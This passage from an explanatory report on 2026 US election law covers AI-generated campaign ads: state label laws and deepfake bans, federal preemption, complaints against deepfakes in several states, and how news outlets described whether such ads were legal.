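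Louisiana avoided the question by excluding federal candidates from its law, but most of the other statutes discussed above either cover federal races or don't mention them. Campaigns could not get an official answer in 2026 because the FEC lacked the quorum it needs to issue advisory opinions.

### Broadcasters and platforms

In 1927, Congress barred radio stations from censoring candidates, and the rule now also covers television. It prevents a station owner from favouring one side by cutting or rewriting the other's message. In *Farmers Educational and Cooperative Union v. WDAY* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a station is immune from defamation suits over what a candidate says on air, since it has no power to remove the statement. Commercial stations must also give federal candidates reasonable access to airtime, so a station can't avoid an objectionable Senate ad by turning away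 all Senate candidates.

These protections apply when a legally qualified candidate's own campaign runs an ad in which the candidate appears or speaks. They protect the station rather than the sponsor. A state order requiring a station to reject a Senate candidate's unlabelled ad, or to put a label over it, would conflict with federal law. If the state instead required the campaign to label the ad before delivering it, the station would not have to censor anything.

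Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) gives online platforms a different kind of protection. It prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of material that somebody else provided, and it overrides state laws that would do so. Platforms can still choose to remove or label posts.

California tested the limits of this protection with AB 2655. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that the law would have required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. X and the video platform Rumble joined Kohls and the Bee in challenging it, and Mendez ruled for them from the bench on 5 August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) states that the law violates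 Section 230 and is pre-empted by it. Mendez therefore did not need to decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment, though the platforms also make that argument on appeal.

A campaign or other advertiser that makes an AI video and posts it without a required label has no defence under Section 230, because it is the provider of the video's content.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, with no exception for elections. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

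Besides the proposed FCC proceeding, President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. These include any that unconstitutionally compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information. A campaign that uses an AI tool might count as a deployer, though the order is mainly about rules for AI companies.

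The order also asked White House advisers to draft a law that would override state AI rules. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. The order did not list election laws among these exemptions, but it allowed for others. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and Congress had not passed such a law by election day. The label laws therefore stayed in force unless a court had blocked them.

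### Advice on a Senate ad in October 2026

In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka, a lawyer at the firm Covington, warns campaigns about the risks of outdated rules written for other problems. A Senate campaign in Michigan that wanted to run a realistic AI video of its opponent would have faced several of these risks at once.

The campaign's lawyer could safely have said that Michigan's campaign finance act required a label on the ad and expressly covered federal races. The rulings from California, Hawaii and Montana did not bind Michigan judges. The lawyer could also have said that if the campaign left the label out, it would have two serious defences, pre-emption and the First Amendment, but neither was certain to succeed.

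The cautious advice was to label the ad with the fuller notice from Michigan's criminal deepfake law, which applied in October because the election was less than 90 days away. The opponent could still have sued for defamation.

A lawyer advising either the campaign or its opponent could only have guessed whether the ad was legal without a label.

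## Individual ads and complaints in Texas, Oregon, Kentucky and Massachusetts

State and local authorities received at least 12 complaints about AI campaign material in 2026, and none seems to have led to a fine. Officials rejected, or said they would reject, five of the complaints, four of them because the material was satire. The year's best-known deepfakes, of the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico, do not appear to have drawn a complaint. Texas does not require labels on AI political ads, and its ban on deepfakes applies only in the last 30 days before an election.

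### The Texas ads

Each Texas campaign could decide for itself whether to tell viewers about AI.

| 2026 | Published by | What AI fabricated | AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | Ken Paxton | Senator John Cornyn dancing with Representative Jasmine Crockett | At the end of the video |
| 21 January | John Cornyn | Representative Wesley Hunt as a "show dog" | None |
| 8 February | Jasmine Crockett | A large crowd around Crockett | Unclear |
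| March | National Republican Senatorial Committee | Talarico reading his own old posts aloud | Small text in one corner |
| June | Citizens for Sanity | Talarico singing in a dress, preaching in the street and other scenes | Unclear |
| September | Ken Paxton | Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech | Unclear |

Paxton, Cornyn and Hunt were rivals for the Republican Senate nomination. The Texas Tribune reviewed the primary candidates' ads and found the "show dog" video from Cornyn's side more sophisticated than the others. The video had no AI disclaimer, so the newspaper had to work out how it was made. Two tools, Hive Moderation and Google's chatbot Gemini, put the probability of AI at 99 percent. Such tools make mistakes, but the video also had blurred signs and a strangely folded American flag. Paxton did label his dancing video, though it looked so much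 like animation that few viewers probably needed the label. Neither campaign explained its choice to the Tribune.

Kat Wall, a Republican running for the Texas House, used deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping in a video ad mocking her opponent's voting record. At the very end, a narrator said the ad was "a parody using AI video tools". A spokesperson told the Tribune that the campaign disclosed its use of AI, made only points it could document, and cited sources so viewers could check them.

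The Senate committee could make a similar defence of its March video, because Talarico really had written the posts. Some viewers on X also saw a note under the video, which an experimental AI contributor had proposed. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, and Super PACs* reports that the note described the video as a deepfake of real statements with a "disclosure watermark".

Later ads kept less of what Talarico had said. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, posted six AI ads about him over several days in June. In *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, Tuquero (2026) checked them against his record. One showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border for armed men. He had once said the border should have a giant welcome mat "and a lock on the door", but the ad left out the lock. Another had him sing about "changing the gender of all your offspring", although he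 had said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. The ads got about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, and the group did not answer Tuquero's questions.

Paxton's September ad mixed real statements with false ones and gave Talarico a fabricated monologue on God and gender. Paxton's campaign released it to coincide with the Republican midterm convention in Dallas, according to the San Antonio Current. According to Rogelberg, Talarico responded that the ad contained lies about him and that he had tried to ban AI deepfakes through legislation.

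### Why the Texas deepfake law did not reach these ads

The 2019 Texas law makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published or distributed "within 30 days of an election". The creator must intend to injure a candidate or influence the result, and The National Law Review notes that the video must also be meant to deceive. The offence is a Class A misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. It has no exception for labelled videos, but a prominent label would make an intent to deceive harder to prove.

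The window for the 3 March primary opened on 1 February, 11 days after Cornyn posted the video of Hunt. The window for the general election opened on 4 October. The Senate committee had published its Talarico video almost seven months earlier, Citizens for Sanity about four months earlier, and Paxton a few weeks earlier.

The Texas clause doesn't address videos that a sponsor posts early and leaves online, though Colorado's guidance explicitly does. Most of the Citizens for Sanity ads were still on the group's X profile on 22 June. If they stayed there into October, a prosecutor could have argued that the group was still distributing them. *H.B. No. 401*, proposed in the Texas Legislature in 2025, would have avoided the problem by deleting the 30-day limit, but the limit still applied in 2026.

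Crockett's ad is the only one in the table that first appeared inside a window. It ended with an image of her in front of a huge crowd, which Gemini identified as made with Google's AI. Her campaign told the Tribune that the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft" but did not say whether it had used AI. Legislators plainly wrote the law with fake attacks in mind, though a prosecutor might have argued that she was trying to influence an election with a video of an event that never took place. No complaint about the ad seems to have followed.

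The law also may not apply to US Senate races. The Dallas Express reports that it covers only state-level races. The clause itself refers to "a candidate" and "an election" without that restriction, though another part of the election code could impose it. If the newspaper is right, none of the ads in the table could have broken the law, whenever they ran, because all of them concerned federal candidates. A Texas appeals court had also struck down a neighbouring clause in 2023, which gave prosecutors another reason for caution.

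A label law would have been simpler to apply, because it depends on whether the ad carried a notice. The Texas House passed one, HB 366, in 2025, despite some members' concerns about free speech. The Senate never assigned it to a committee, according to the Dallas Observer. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick presides over the Senate.

### The complaint against Dan Patrick

In September 2026, Vikki Goodwin, a Democratic state representative running against Patrick, filed a criminal complaint against him with the police under the deepfake law over two of his campaign's AI ads (Leggio, 2026, *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*). She filed it in Travis County, which includes Austin (Koithan, 2026, *Candidate Vikki Goodwin reports Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick to law enforcement*). The campaign had depicted her as a killjoy at a University of Texas football game, in a shirt that read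 "taxes" instead of "Texas". The ads also showed Talarico and Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor.

This was a state race, so the doubt about federal candidates did not arise. The dispute was over when the 30-day window opened. Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting, according to Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*. Early voting began on 19 October, so her window would have opened on 19 September, two days before the news of her complaint. If the window is counted back from election day, her complaint came almost two weeks too early. Her reading makes practical sense, because a deepfake released just before early voting can influence early voters. But the phrase "within 30 days of an election" fits election day better, and courts usually resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's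 favour.

Patrick's campaign called the video "obvious parody" and later took the ads down, before 4 October. On the ordinary reading, the law's window opens on that date, so there would be nothing to prosecute if the ads stayed down. Neither the police nor a prosecutor seems to have made a decision since.

### Oregon and the Lockwood videos

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1571* (2024) requires a campaign communication that includes "synthetic media" to disclose that the image, audio or video "has been manipulated". The bill sets no minimum size for the notice and does not require it to mention AI. It applies year-round and regardless of how much the sponsor spent, so it can cover a free social media post.

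Synthetic media must be a realistic but false depiction of a person, made with AI "or similar digital technology". A reasonable viewer must believe that it shows a real individual in something that did not occur, and it must leave a materially different impression from "the unaltered, original version". The last condition fits a doctored photograph better than a fully AI-generated video, which has no original. Satire and parody are exempt.

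Any voter can complain to the Secretary of State, but not anonymously. The secretary cannot impose the fine, which can be up to $10,000, and has to ask a court to do it. The court must make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, so a weak case could cost the state money.

Jonathan Lockwood, who ran in the Republican primary for Oregon's 5th Congressional District, posted several AI videos on his campaign's Facebook page. In one, Governor Tina Kotek and Representative Janelle Bynum, the Democrat he hoped to face, menace terrified children in what looks like a Satanic ritual. Kotek's eyes glow red, Bynum has claws, and blood pours from a statue of a winged goat. In another, Bynum wears an exaggerated McDonald's uniform, a reference to the restaurants she used to run, and hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. Neither video had an AI label. Bynum was a sponsor of the disclosure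 bill when she was a state legislator.

Mary Doyle, a Democrat running for Congress in another district, complained on 15 May, four days before the primary, which Lockwood lost. VanderHart reports that Lockwood denied breaking the law, citing its exemption for satire and parody. He also told officials that nobody could mistake such outlandish ads for reality, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026). Commenters under both videos had spotted the AI immediately.

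His defence looks strong for the ritual video. The state could reply that viewers would recognise the real Bynum even if they knew the scene was invented, and the law's awkward definition may allow that reading. But the depiction must also be realistic, and this one is not, because it shows her with claws. Another of Lockwood's posts seemed to show AI-made rioters swarming Trump supporters in Portland. Viewers could more easily have mistaken that for news footage, but it may not depict any identifiable individual, in which case the law does not cover it.

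In a statement, Lockwood called the complaint "frivolous" and the law unconstitutional. Lockwood also blamed Democrats for passing the law, but it had passed with broad support from both parties. The investigation was still open in August, and no outcome seems to have emerged since.

### Ordinary-looking pictures in Oregon

Two other Oregon complaints concern less extravagant material that probably fits the statute better. The website of Brooke West, a candidate for the Deschutes County Commission, showed her with two dogs in front of snowy mountains and at a building site in a construction company's hat. A consultant for one of her opponents complained on 17 April that AI seemed to have generated or altered the pictures, according to The Source's *Deschutes County Candidate Accused of Illegal AI Fake Out on Campaign Website*. The state opened an investigation 12 days later. West did not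 respond to the newspaper's questions.

Those pictures are not parody, and the law has no exemption for candidates who depict themselves. If AI did put West on a building site she never visited, voters might have drawn a false conclusion about her experience in construction. The investigation was still active in July, by which time the law had been in force for two years without a penalty.

In October, the Oregon Secretary of State's office received a complaint about a photograph of Julia Brim-Edwards, a candidate for Multnomah County chair. A political action committee called Don't Rank Julia had posted the picture on its website and Instagram account without an AI disclaimer. It resembled a frame from a 2023 television interview, but with greyer skin, a grim expression and brown leaves on the trees behind her. The complainant, who had donated to Brim-Edwards' campaign, wrote that the image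 made her look 15 to 20 years older.

OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026) reports better technical evidence than most such disputes have. The picture's metadata indicated that it was "made with Google AI", and two online detectors also identified it as AI-made. A major donor to the committee said the volunteer who designed the website had told her it was "edited in Photoshop, not AI". Even if that were true, the law might still apply, because it also covers "similar digital technology". The picture also has an unaltered original, the interview footage, while Lockwood's videos have none. The committee took the picture off its website after OPB asked about it, but it was still on Instagram the next day.

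Accusations of AI use can also be wrong. That same month, the Oregon Journalism Project withdrew an article that had called a widely shared video of Nafisa Fai, a Washington County commissioner, a deepfake. The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake* (2026) reports that the project had published a manipulated image that somebody had given it.

### Kentucky and Massachusetts

Supporters of both candidates used AI in the Republican primary between Representative Thomas Massie and Ed Gallrein in northern Kentucky. The "throuple" ad against Massie showed him dining, checking into a hotel and holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. One pro-Massie ad featured an elephant with Trump-like hair and a MAGA cap, and another showed Gallrein deserting Trump in a foxhole. Axios describes all three ads but does not name their sponsors, and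 it is unclear which, if any, had an AI disclaimer.

Kentucky had passed a label law the year before. Such laws usually cover content like the hotel and foxhole scenes, which show real people doing things they did not do, but not content like the elephant. The sponsors could have argued that the scenes were satire, or that federal law overrode the state's rule in a race for Congress. No one seems to have raised those arguments before a Kentucky official or judge in a complaint or lawsuit, so it is unclear whether the law required an AI disclaimer on the hotel and foxhole ads.

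Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, ran a radio ad that used AI to imitate Governor Maura Healey's voice. WBUR, a Boston public radio station, covered the ad on 3 February 2026 and called the state an "unregulated landscape". The state's temporary measure on election deepfakes had expired a year earlier, so no AI law required Shortsleeve to tell listeners that the voice was not Healey's.

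The deepfake bills that the Massachusetts House passed that month failed in July, so the ad would have needed no AI disclaimer in November either. Texas's deepfake law would not have applied to the ad, since it covers only video. Oregon's law covers audio, so it could have applied, depending on whether the imitation was realistic and whether it counted as parody.

### Decisions in Colorado and Montana

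Colorado seems to have issued the only formal ruling of 2026 on a complaint under a state law on AI disclaimers. In June, the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, posted a 45-second video against Proposition NN, a measure to let the state keep more tax revenue for schools. The video showed an AI version of Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator who sponsored the measure, as a supermarket cashier refusing to give a customer change. For about three seconds, small text read, "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?"

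Kipp, who was running for re-election, complained on 5 August, the first day of Colorado's 90-day window. The video was still online almost three weeks later, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state's deepfake disclosure law*. The state's Elections Division took up the case in September and concluded that the institute had left out the clear and conspicuous disclaimer the law requires.

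The hearing officer, Macon Cowles, agreed that the label was too small and too brief to meet the statute, but dismissed the complaint because the video was satire or parody, which the statute exempts. The division had argued that the video was political advocacy and did not parody anything Kipp had said or done. The institute replied that no reasonable person would take the scene for a real event. Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reported the decision on 25 November, three weeks after voters had approved the proposition.

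The three complaints about Dan Bartel's AI mailers in Montana ended in much the same way. In *Declaration of Commissioner Christopher J. Gallus* (Gallus, 2026), the state's election regulator explains that his office tends to accept any complaint that meets basic requirements, so that voters without legal training are not at a disadvantage. He received the complaints on 28 April and 4 May, and asked for a response within days. He extended the deadline, partly because the law was so new, and received a response on 10 August. Ten days later, he declared that the mailers were satire.

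Gallus reached that conclusion without further investigation, but the complaints had been open for more than three months. A sponsor with a good satire defence may still have to hire a lawyer and wait through much of a campaign for an answer. A candidate with a valid complaint could face the same delay.

### Warning letters and the number of complaints

Some candidates wrote to their opponents instead of complaining to a regulator. In Wisconsin, lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat running for Congress, sent Representative Derrick Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter on 30 September. In one of his AI videos, Cooke appeared to promise to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". She called the videos defamatory (Epperson, 2026, *Cooke calls Van Orden's AI deepfake videos defamatory, threatens legal action*). Van Orden replied publicly with an AI video of a duck shouting "cease and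 desist".

A defamation claim may have been a more useful threat than Wisconsin's label law. That law would at most have required a short notice and imposed a $1,000 fine, and it is unclear whether it covers a post on a candidate's own X account. In North Carolina, which has no label law, the Democratic candidate Jessica Bichler sent a similar letter to State Senator Michael Lee in August.

The table counts only complaints to an authority. Eleven were made under label laws, and the one in Texas was under the state's ban.

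| State | Complaints | What they concerned | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 3 | The Kipp video and two other cases | One dismissed as satire, two pending in late November |
| Montana | 3 | Bartel's mailers | Regulator found satire and said he would dismiss all three |
| New York | 1 | AI ads by Bruce Blakeman, candidate for governor | No outcome known |
| Oregon | 4 | Lockwood, West, the Brim-Edwards photograph and one other | One declined, three open when last reported |
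| Texas | 1 | Patrick's ads about Goodwin | No outcome known |

There were probably more complaints, since a dispute over a county race may never reach the news and regulators do not always publish the complaints they receive. These 12 are also not comparable with the roughly 160 unlabelled ads on the Wesleyan list, because the project does not track advertising like Bartel's mailers or the photographs on West's website.

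Most of the known complainants were rivals, their consultants or donors, or the politicians shown, all of whom had a reason to look for violations. An AI-made handshake in a Wisconsin ad can break the label law without giving anybody a reason to complain. Complaints will therefore miss many of the least noticeable violations, while officials spend months on ads showing demons or supermarket cashiers that may not need a label.

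## How news outlets told voters whether the ads were legal

In the two weeks before the election, Pennsylvanians could read in one news report that a new state law required advertisers to disclose their use of AI, and in another that state law did not regulate AI-generated candidates in election ads. Both reports had a basis in fact, because the new law covers commercial advertising. A voter who saw only the first could easily have concluded that an unlabelled campaign ad was illegal.

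Local news stories like these show what voters heard about the rules. Some described the law well, and others made errors that would change a voter's view of a particular ad.

### A deepfake of Pennsylvania's governor

In October 2026, the campaign of Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, released an attack ad with a deepfake of Josh Shapiro, the Democratic incumbent. It is unclear whether the ad carried an AI disclaimer. The state did not require one, and because the race was for state office, there was no question of whether federal law overrode state law.

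Shapiro had been the subject of AI images for about a year by then. Spotlight PA (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, described mock magazine covers that State Senator Doug Mastriano posted to criticise the governor over a late budget. Mastriano did not confirm that he had used AI, but some words on the covers were indecipherable, a common sign of AI. Garrity's campaign had posted an AI image of Shapiro in front of the Hollywood sign, holding a placard that read "Newsom Shapiro 2028". Her spokesman called it a parody of the governor's supposed presidential ambitions.

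In a version of the story that the Altoona Mirror (2026) printed in March, the same spokesman, Matt Beynon, said the campaign's policy on AI was not to produce "anything that is misleading the viewer to believe something is real". A campaign can keep that promise without labelling its ads, as long as the joke is obvious. Pennsylvania's election law did not require campaigns to avoid misleading viewers in this way or to label their use of AI.

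CBS's Pittsburgh station covered the legal question on 21 October in CBS News' *AI-generated political ads have appeared in Pennsylvania* (2026). The full headline included the question of whether such ads were allowed. Pennsylvania law allowed them, with or without a label, but other rules still applied. Shapiro could have sued for defamation if the ad made a damaging factual claim that the campaign knew was false. If a television station sold Garrity's campaign the airtime, federal law generally barred the station from removing the deepfake.

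Six days later, and a week before the vote, the central Pennsylvania public radio station WPSU covered the same Garrity ad under the headline *Pa. law doesn't regulate AI-generated candidates in election ads* (Roach, 2026). The headline answered the legal question directly, and anyone who read only that would have had the right idea about labels.

The headline needs a small qualification because Shapiro signed a bill in July 2025 that added deepfakes to the state's digital forgery law (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That law isn't specific to elections and doesn't require AI disclaimers. A prosecutor might try to use it against a fraudulent deepfake of a candidate, but it would be a strange law to use against an ordinary attack ad.

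Roach's headline adds that some people hoped to change the law. The main bill was House Bill 811, which the state House had passed in June 2025 but the Senate had not. Representative Chris Pielli, one of its lead sponsors, said in a statement published by the Pennsylvania House Democrats that the bill would ban campaign ads containing an AI impersonation of a candidate if the candidate had not consented and the ad's sponsor intended to "unduly influence" the election.

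As Pielli described it, the bill was closer to Minnesota's ban than to a label law. Garrity presumably did not have Shapiro's consent, so a dispute over her ad would have been about what counts as undue influence, since every attack ad is meant to influence an election. Shapiro's administration supported the bill, as did the advocacy group Common Cause of Pennsylvania and the technology company Unisys. Pennsylvania bills lapse at the end of each two-year session, and the latest session ended on 30 November 2026. Unless the Senate acted in the final weeks, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

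### The advertising law that Shapiro signed

On 22 October, the day after CBS asked whether AI political ads were allowed, Shapiro signed the Artificial Intelligence Deceptive Advertising Act (Senate Bill 806, now Act 99). The act does not affect whether Garrity's ad needed a label, but voters would have had trouble telling that from the announcements.

The act applies when an advertiser uses AI content in a way that creates "a false consumer perception about the nature, origin or authenticity" of goods or services. The content can be images, video or audio that AI generated or significantly modified. The ad must disclose that AI made or altered some of its content. The disclosure must be easy to notice and appear when the AI content first does. The penalty is up to $3,000.

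An ad that attacks a governor doesn't offer goods or services. The act also didn't take effect until 21 December, seven weeks after the election.

| Ad running after 21 December | Does Act 99 require a notice? |
|---|---|
| A restaurant's AI picture of a burger, bigger and fresher than the one it serves | Yes |
| A restaurant's AI picture that matches its burger closely | Unclear |
| A campaign shop's AI picture of a hat, finer than the hat it sells | Probably |
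| A campaign's deepfake of its opponent | No |

Two Pittsburgh television stations ran headlines about the act that left out this limit and didn't mention goods, services or consumers. WPXI's *Law requiring advertisers to disclose when they are using AI passes* (2026) appeared on the day of the signing, 12 days before the election. CBS News ran *Pennsylvania one of the first states to require disclosures on AI-generated ads*. The CBS headline would be false if it referred to political ads, since more than two dozen other states already required AI disclaimers on at least some of those. But few voters would have known that, and many of them probably had campaign ads in mind when they thought about AI ads.

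Shapiro's statement was broader than the headlines. He wrote on Facebook that "any advertisement in the Commonwealth that uses AI technology" would have to make that clear, quoted in WHYY's *Pa. is taking aim at ‘AI slop’ in advertisements* (2026). Read literally, this includes Garrity's ad. There is no sign that Shapiro meant to include it, and politicians often oversell bills when they sign them. But his opponent had just published a deepfake of him, so his followers had a particular reason to connect his statement to the ad.

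The bill's lead sponsor, Senator Nick Pisciottano, also described its scope inconsistently. He told CBS that an AI-generated ad on Facebook or elsewhere online would have to carry a disclaimer at the bottom. He later told WHYY that the law covered AI content that gives consumers a false impression, but not "every minor digital edit".

Libby O'Neill, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, pointed out the gap the day after the signing. In the firm's *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (2026), she argued that even the commercial rule is hard to interpret, because "false" could mean two things. Any use of AI to depict a product might create a false perception, so every AI picture of a burger would need a notice. Or a notice might be required only if the picture also misrepresents the burger, for instance by making it look larger. A senator raised a similar objection during the debate, complaining that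 the bill "does not tell us false as compared to what", but neither chamber changed the wording.

O'Neill also noted that the notice is not a defence. A restaurant that labels a misleading picture can still face a false advertising claim, because the act preserves other legal remedies. But under election laws like South Dakota's, a disclaimer can make a deceptive deepfake legal.

She compared the act with laws in New York and California on "synthetic performers", meaning AI-generated people in ads. Both states also have separate laws requiring labels on political ads. Pennsylvania has only the commercial rule, so it is especially easy there to mistake that rule for one on political ads.

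WHYY, a public broadcaster in Philadelphia, gave general readers a fuller explanation on 9 November, six days after the election. Its article is mostly about restaurants that customers had accused of advertising with AI food pictures. It contrasts Shapiro's statement with the act's narrower text and quotes O'Neill on the difference, so the two most careful accounts of the act rely on the same lawyer. This reliance matters little for campaign ads, because the phrase "goods or services" is in the act itself, but another lawyer or a court might interpret "false" differently.

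The broad headlines came out before the election, but WHYY's correction came after it. O'Neill's note was also available beforehand, but she wrote it for people who buy and produce advertising. Of these accounts, only Roach's headline told a general audience directly, before election day, that Pennsylvania did not regulate AI versions of candidates.

### Vermont's label law and how others described it

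Vermont had a label law, but it covered only some fakes, so voters there needed a more complicated answer about whether an ad was legal. The Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026), known first as S.23 and then as Act 75, took effect when Governor Phil Scott signed it on 5 March 2026.

Act 75 covers images, audio and video of a person that someone created or intentionally manipulated with digital technology, including AI. The result must seem realistic to a reasonable person. It must also either injure a candidate's reputation or be an attempt to unduly influence an election by giving voters materially false information. Anyone who knowingly distributes such material in the 90 days before an election must include a notice. The act exempts satire and parody, broadcasters paid to air the material, and online platforms that carry other people's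 posts.

In practice, the window lasted longer than 90 days. Vermont held its primary on 11 August, so the first window opened on 13 May. The window for the general election opened on 5 August, before the first had closed, so the law applied continuously until 3 November.

The notice must state that digital technology manipulated or generated the media and that it "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". It doesn't have to mention AI, so an ad could comply without carrying an AI disclaimer in the strict sense, as in Colorado. In a video, the notice must stay on screen throughout. In an audio recording, it must come at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes if the recording is longer than that.

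Under Act 75, a knowing and intentional violation can lead to a fine of up to $1,000, or up to $10,000 for a repeat within five years. If the violator meant to cause violence or bodily harm, the maximum is $5,000 for a first violation and $15,000 for a repeat. The attorney general and the state's attorneys, who are local prosecutors, can investigate and go to court. The candidate shown can also ask a court to stop the material from spreading, but the act doesn't provide for damages.

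The advocacy group VPIRG explained Vermont's law to the public in *S.23, An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections*, and the Vermont Association of Broadcasters published a guide for television and radio stations, *What You Need to Know* (2026). In July, the website VTDigger and the Burlington newspaper Seven Days described the law in their reports on a lawsuit against it. VTDigger's report was *Content creator ‘Planet Hank’ sues Vermont attorney general over AI video probe* (Robinson, 2026).

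| Account | Material that needs a notice within 90 days of an election |
|---|---|
| Text of Act 75 | Realistic fakes of a person that injure a candidate's reputation, or that try to sway the result unduly with materially false information |
| VPIRG | Any campaign media with AI-generated images, audio or video |
| Vermont Association of Broadcasters | Ads containing deceptive and fraudulent synthetic media, as the act defines it |
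| Robinson | AI-generated media that injures a candidate's reputation, with an exemption for parody |
| Seven Days | AI-generated attack ads that promote materially false information, with an exemption for satire and parody |

VPIRG's opening description is much too broad. It would require a notice from a candidate who used AI to draw a barn in the background of her own ad. The act would not require one, because a barn is not a person and the picture harms nobody's reputation. The group mentions deepfakes of candidates later, but as an addition to the general rule.

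The guide for broadcasters is closest to the text of the act. It mentions only ads, which is reasonable for its audience, but the act also covers posts that nobody paid to promote.

The description in Seven Days mixes the act's separate tests for fakes that mislead voters and fakes that injure a candidate. Only the first test includes "materially false information." Someone relying on the newspaper's summary might therefore think that a video like the Senate Republicans' deepfake of James Talarico, which had him read out posts he had really written, needed no notice in Vermont because the words were true. The second test depends on whether the fake looks realistic and injures the candidate's reputation, and a video of that kind could well do both.

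Robinson's description includes reputation but omits the requirement that the fake look realistic, which is the main issue with the video that led to the lawsuit.

### The Balint video

On 7 June, Hank Poitras, who films police arrests and posts political content as "Planet Hank", shared an AI video about Becca Balint, Vermont's Democratic member of the US House. In the video, Balint makes arrogant statements, then Mark Coester, a Republican hoping to run against her, scoops her up with a digger and drops her into a dumpster outside the State House. The video had more than 30,000 views, according to Poitras's lawsuit. It had no AI disclaimer, and Seven Days wrote in its first report that nothing in the video showed who had made it or that it was a political ad.

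Three days after the post, WAMC, a public radio station in neighbouring New York, reported that Coester, who had not made the video, had attacked "proposed laws" on digitally manufactured content (*Vermont GOP chair chastises Republican House candidate*, 2026). Listeners could have got the impression that Vermont had no law on such videos. Coester may have meant other bills, but Act 75 had been in force for three months and was about to be used for the first time in a prominent case.

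On 12 June, the office of Attorney General Charity Clark, a Democrat, wrote to Poitras that the video might have violated the act. It isn't clear whether anybody had complained. The office demanded to know whether he had made the video, with what tools and prompts, and whether he had meant it to look realistic. It mentioned possible criminal prosecution but indicated that it would drop the matter if he added the notice.

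Poitras sued in federal court on 8 July instead. He argued that only a very young child or an unusually gullible person would think the video was real, and that the law violated the First Amendment in any case. He also accused Clark of protecting a political ally, since none of her office's questions mentioned Coester.

His satire argument seems strong for the dumpster scene. It is harder to apply to the invented statements, because a politician talking outside a State House is an ordinary sight. The act's wording doesn't help much, because a "realistic representation" of a candidate could mean that the person looks real or that the whole event does. Oregon's law is similarly unclear about Jonathan Lockwood's demon videos.

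Both July articles included the lawmakers' defence that they had chosen disclosure over a ban in order to protect free speech. Robinson quotes Representative Chea Waters Evans, who told the House that the bill "doesn't ban anything at all". That's true only for people willing to add the notice, because the act forbids distribution without it and a court can order the distribution to stop.

In September, a federal judge sided with Poitras. Charles (2026) wrote in *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the decision blocked the attorney general's investigation, and a VTDigger report from 9 September said the same. By October, VTDigger was describing the outcome more broadly, with Flavin (2026) writing in *Vermont's 'slopaganda' problem* that AI political content had gained traction after a "successful challenge" to the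 state's law.

A reader could take that phrase to mean that Vermont no longer required labels. But if the order stopped only the investigation of Poitras, other people distributing realistic fakes of candidates still had to label them.

Flavin's account of Montana has a similar weakness. She reports that Judge Susan Watters struck down the state's law, but O'Neil, who reported the ruling for Montana listeners, described an order protecting only one former legislator and his committee. Vermonters who read Flavin's article would have thought Montana had lost its law altogether. Flavin also reports that Watters ruled as she did because the law's satire exemption forced officials to make subjective judgments about protected speech, and that Vermont's law has the same exemption. This comparison is useful because it suggests that an exemption meant to protect a law can also be a reason to attack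 it.

The investigation of Poitras also seems to have inspired imitators, or at least failed to deter them. Curtis Hier told Flavin that he founded the political committee Flip Vermont Red in September after somebody said they wished they could "Planet Hank" an independent candidate for the state Senate. The committee's first Facebook post put critical text over a real photograph of a Democratic senator. Act 75 wouldn't cover the photograph unless somebody had altered her appearance or actions in it.

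Two weeks before the election, Flanders (2026), in *AI Political Ads Are Proliferating in Vermont, but Are Clearly Fakes*, reported for Seven Days that nobody had so far tried to convince Vermont voters that AI images were real. This is a judgment about honesty, but it also nearly answers the legal question in Vermont, because Act 75 doesn't require a notice on an ad that no reasonable person would find realistic. It wouldn't answer that question in Wisconsin, where an AI video by a political committee needs a label even if it is obviously fake.

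### Answers from Massachusetts, North Carolina and Maine

Massachusetts had no law on AI in campaign ads, and outlets there told voters so from early in the year. WBUR (2026) reported this in February when it covered Brian Shortsleeve's radio ad, which imitated Governor Maura Healey's voice. It also explained that other states had passed either prohibitions or disclosure rules. Its summary of California was more careful than most because it reported that a court had struck down one of the state's laws and explained why.

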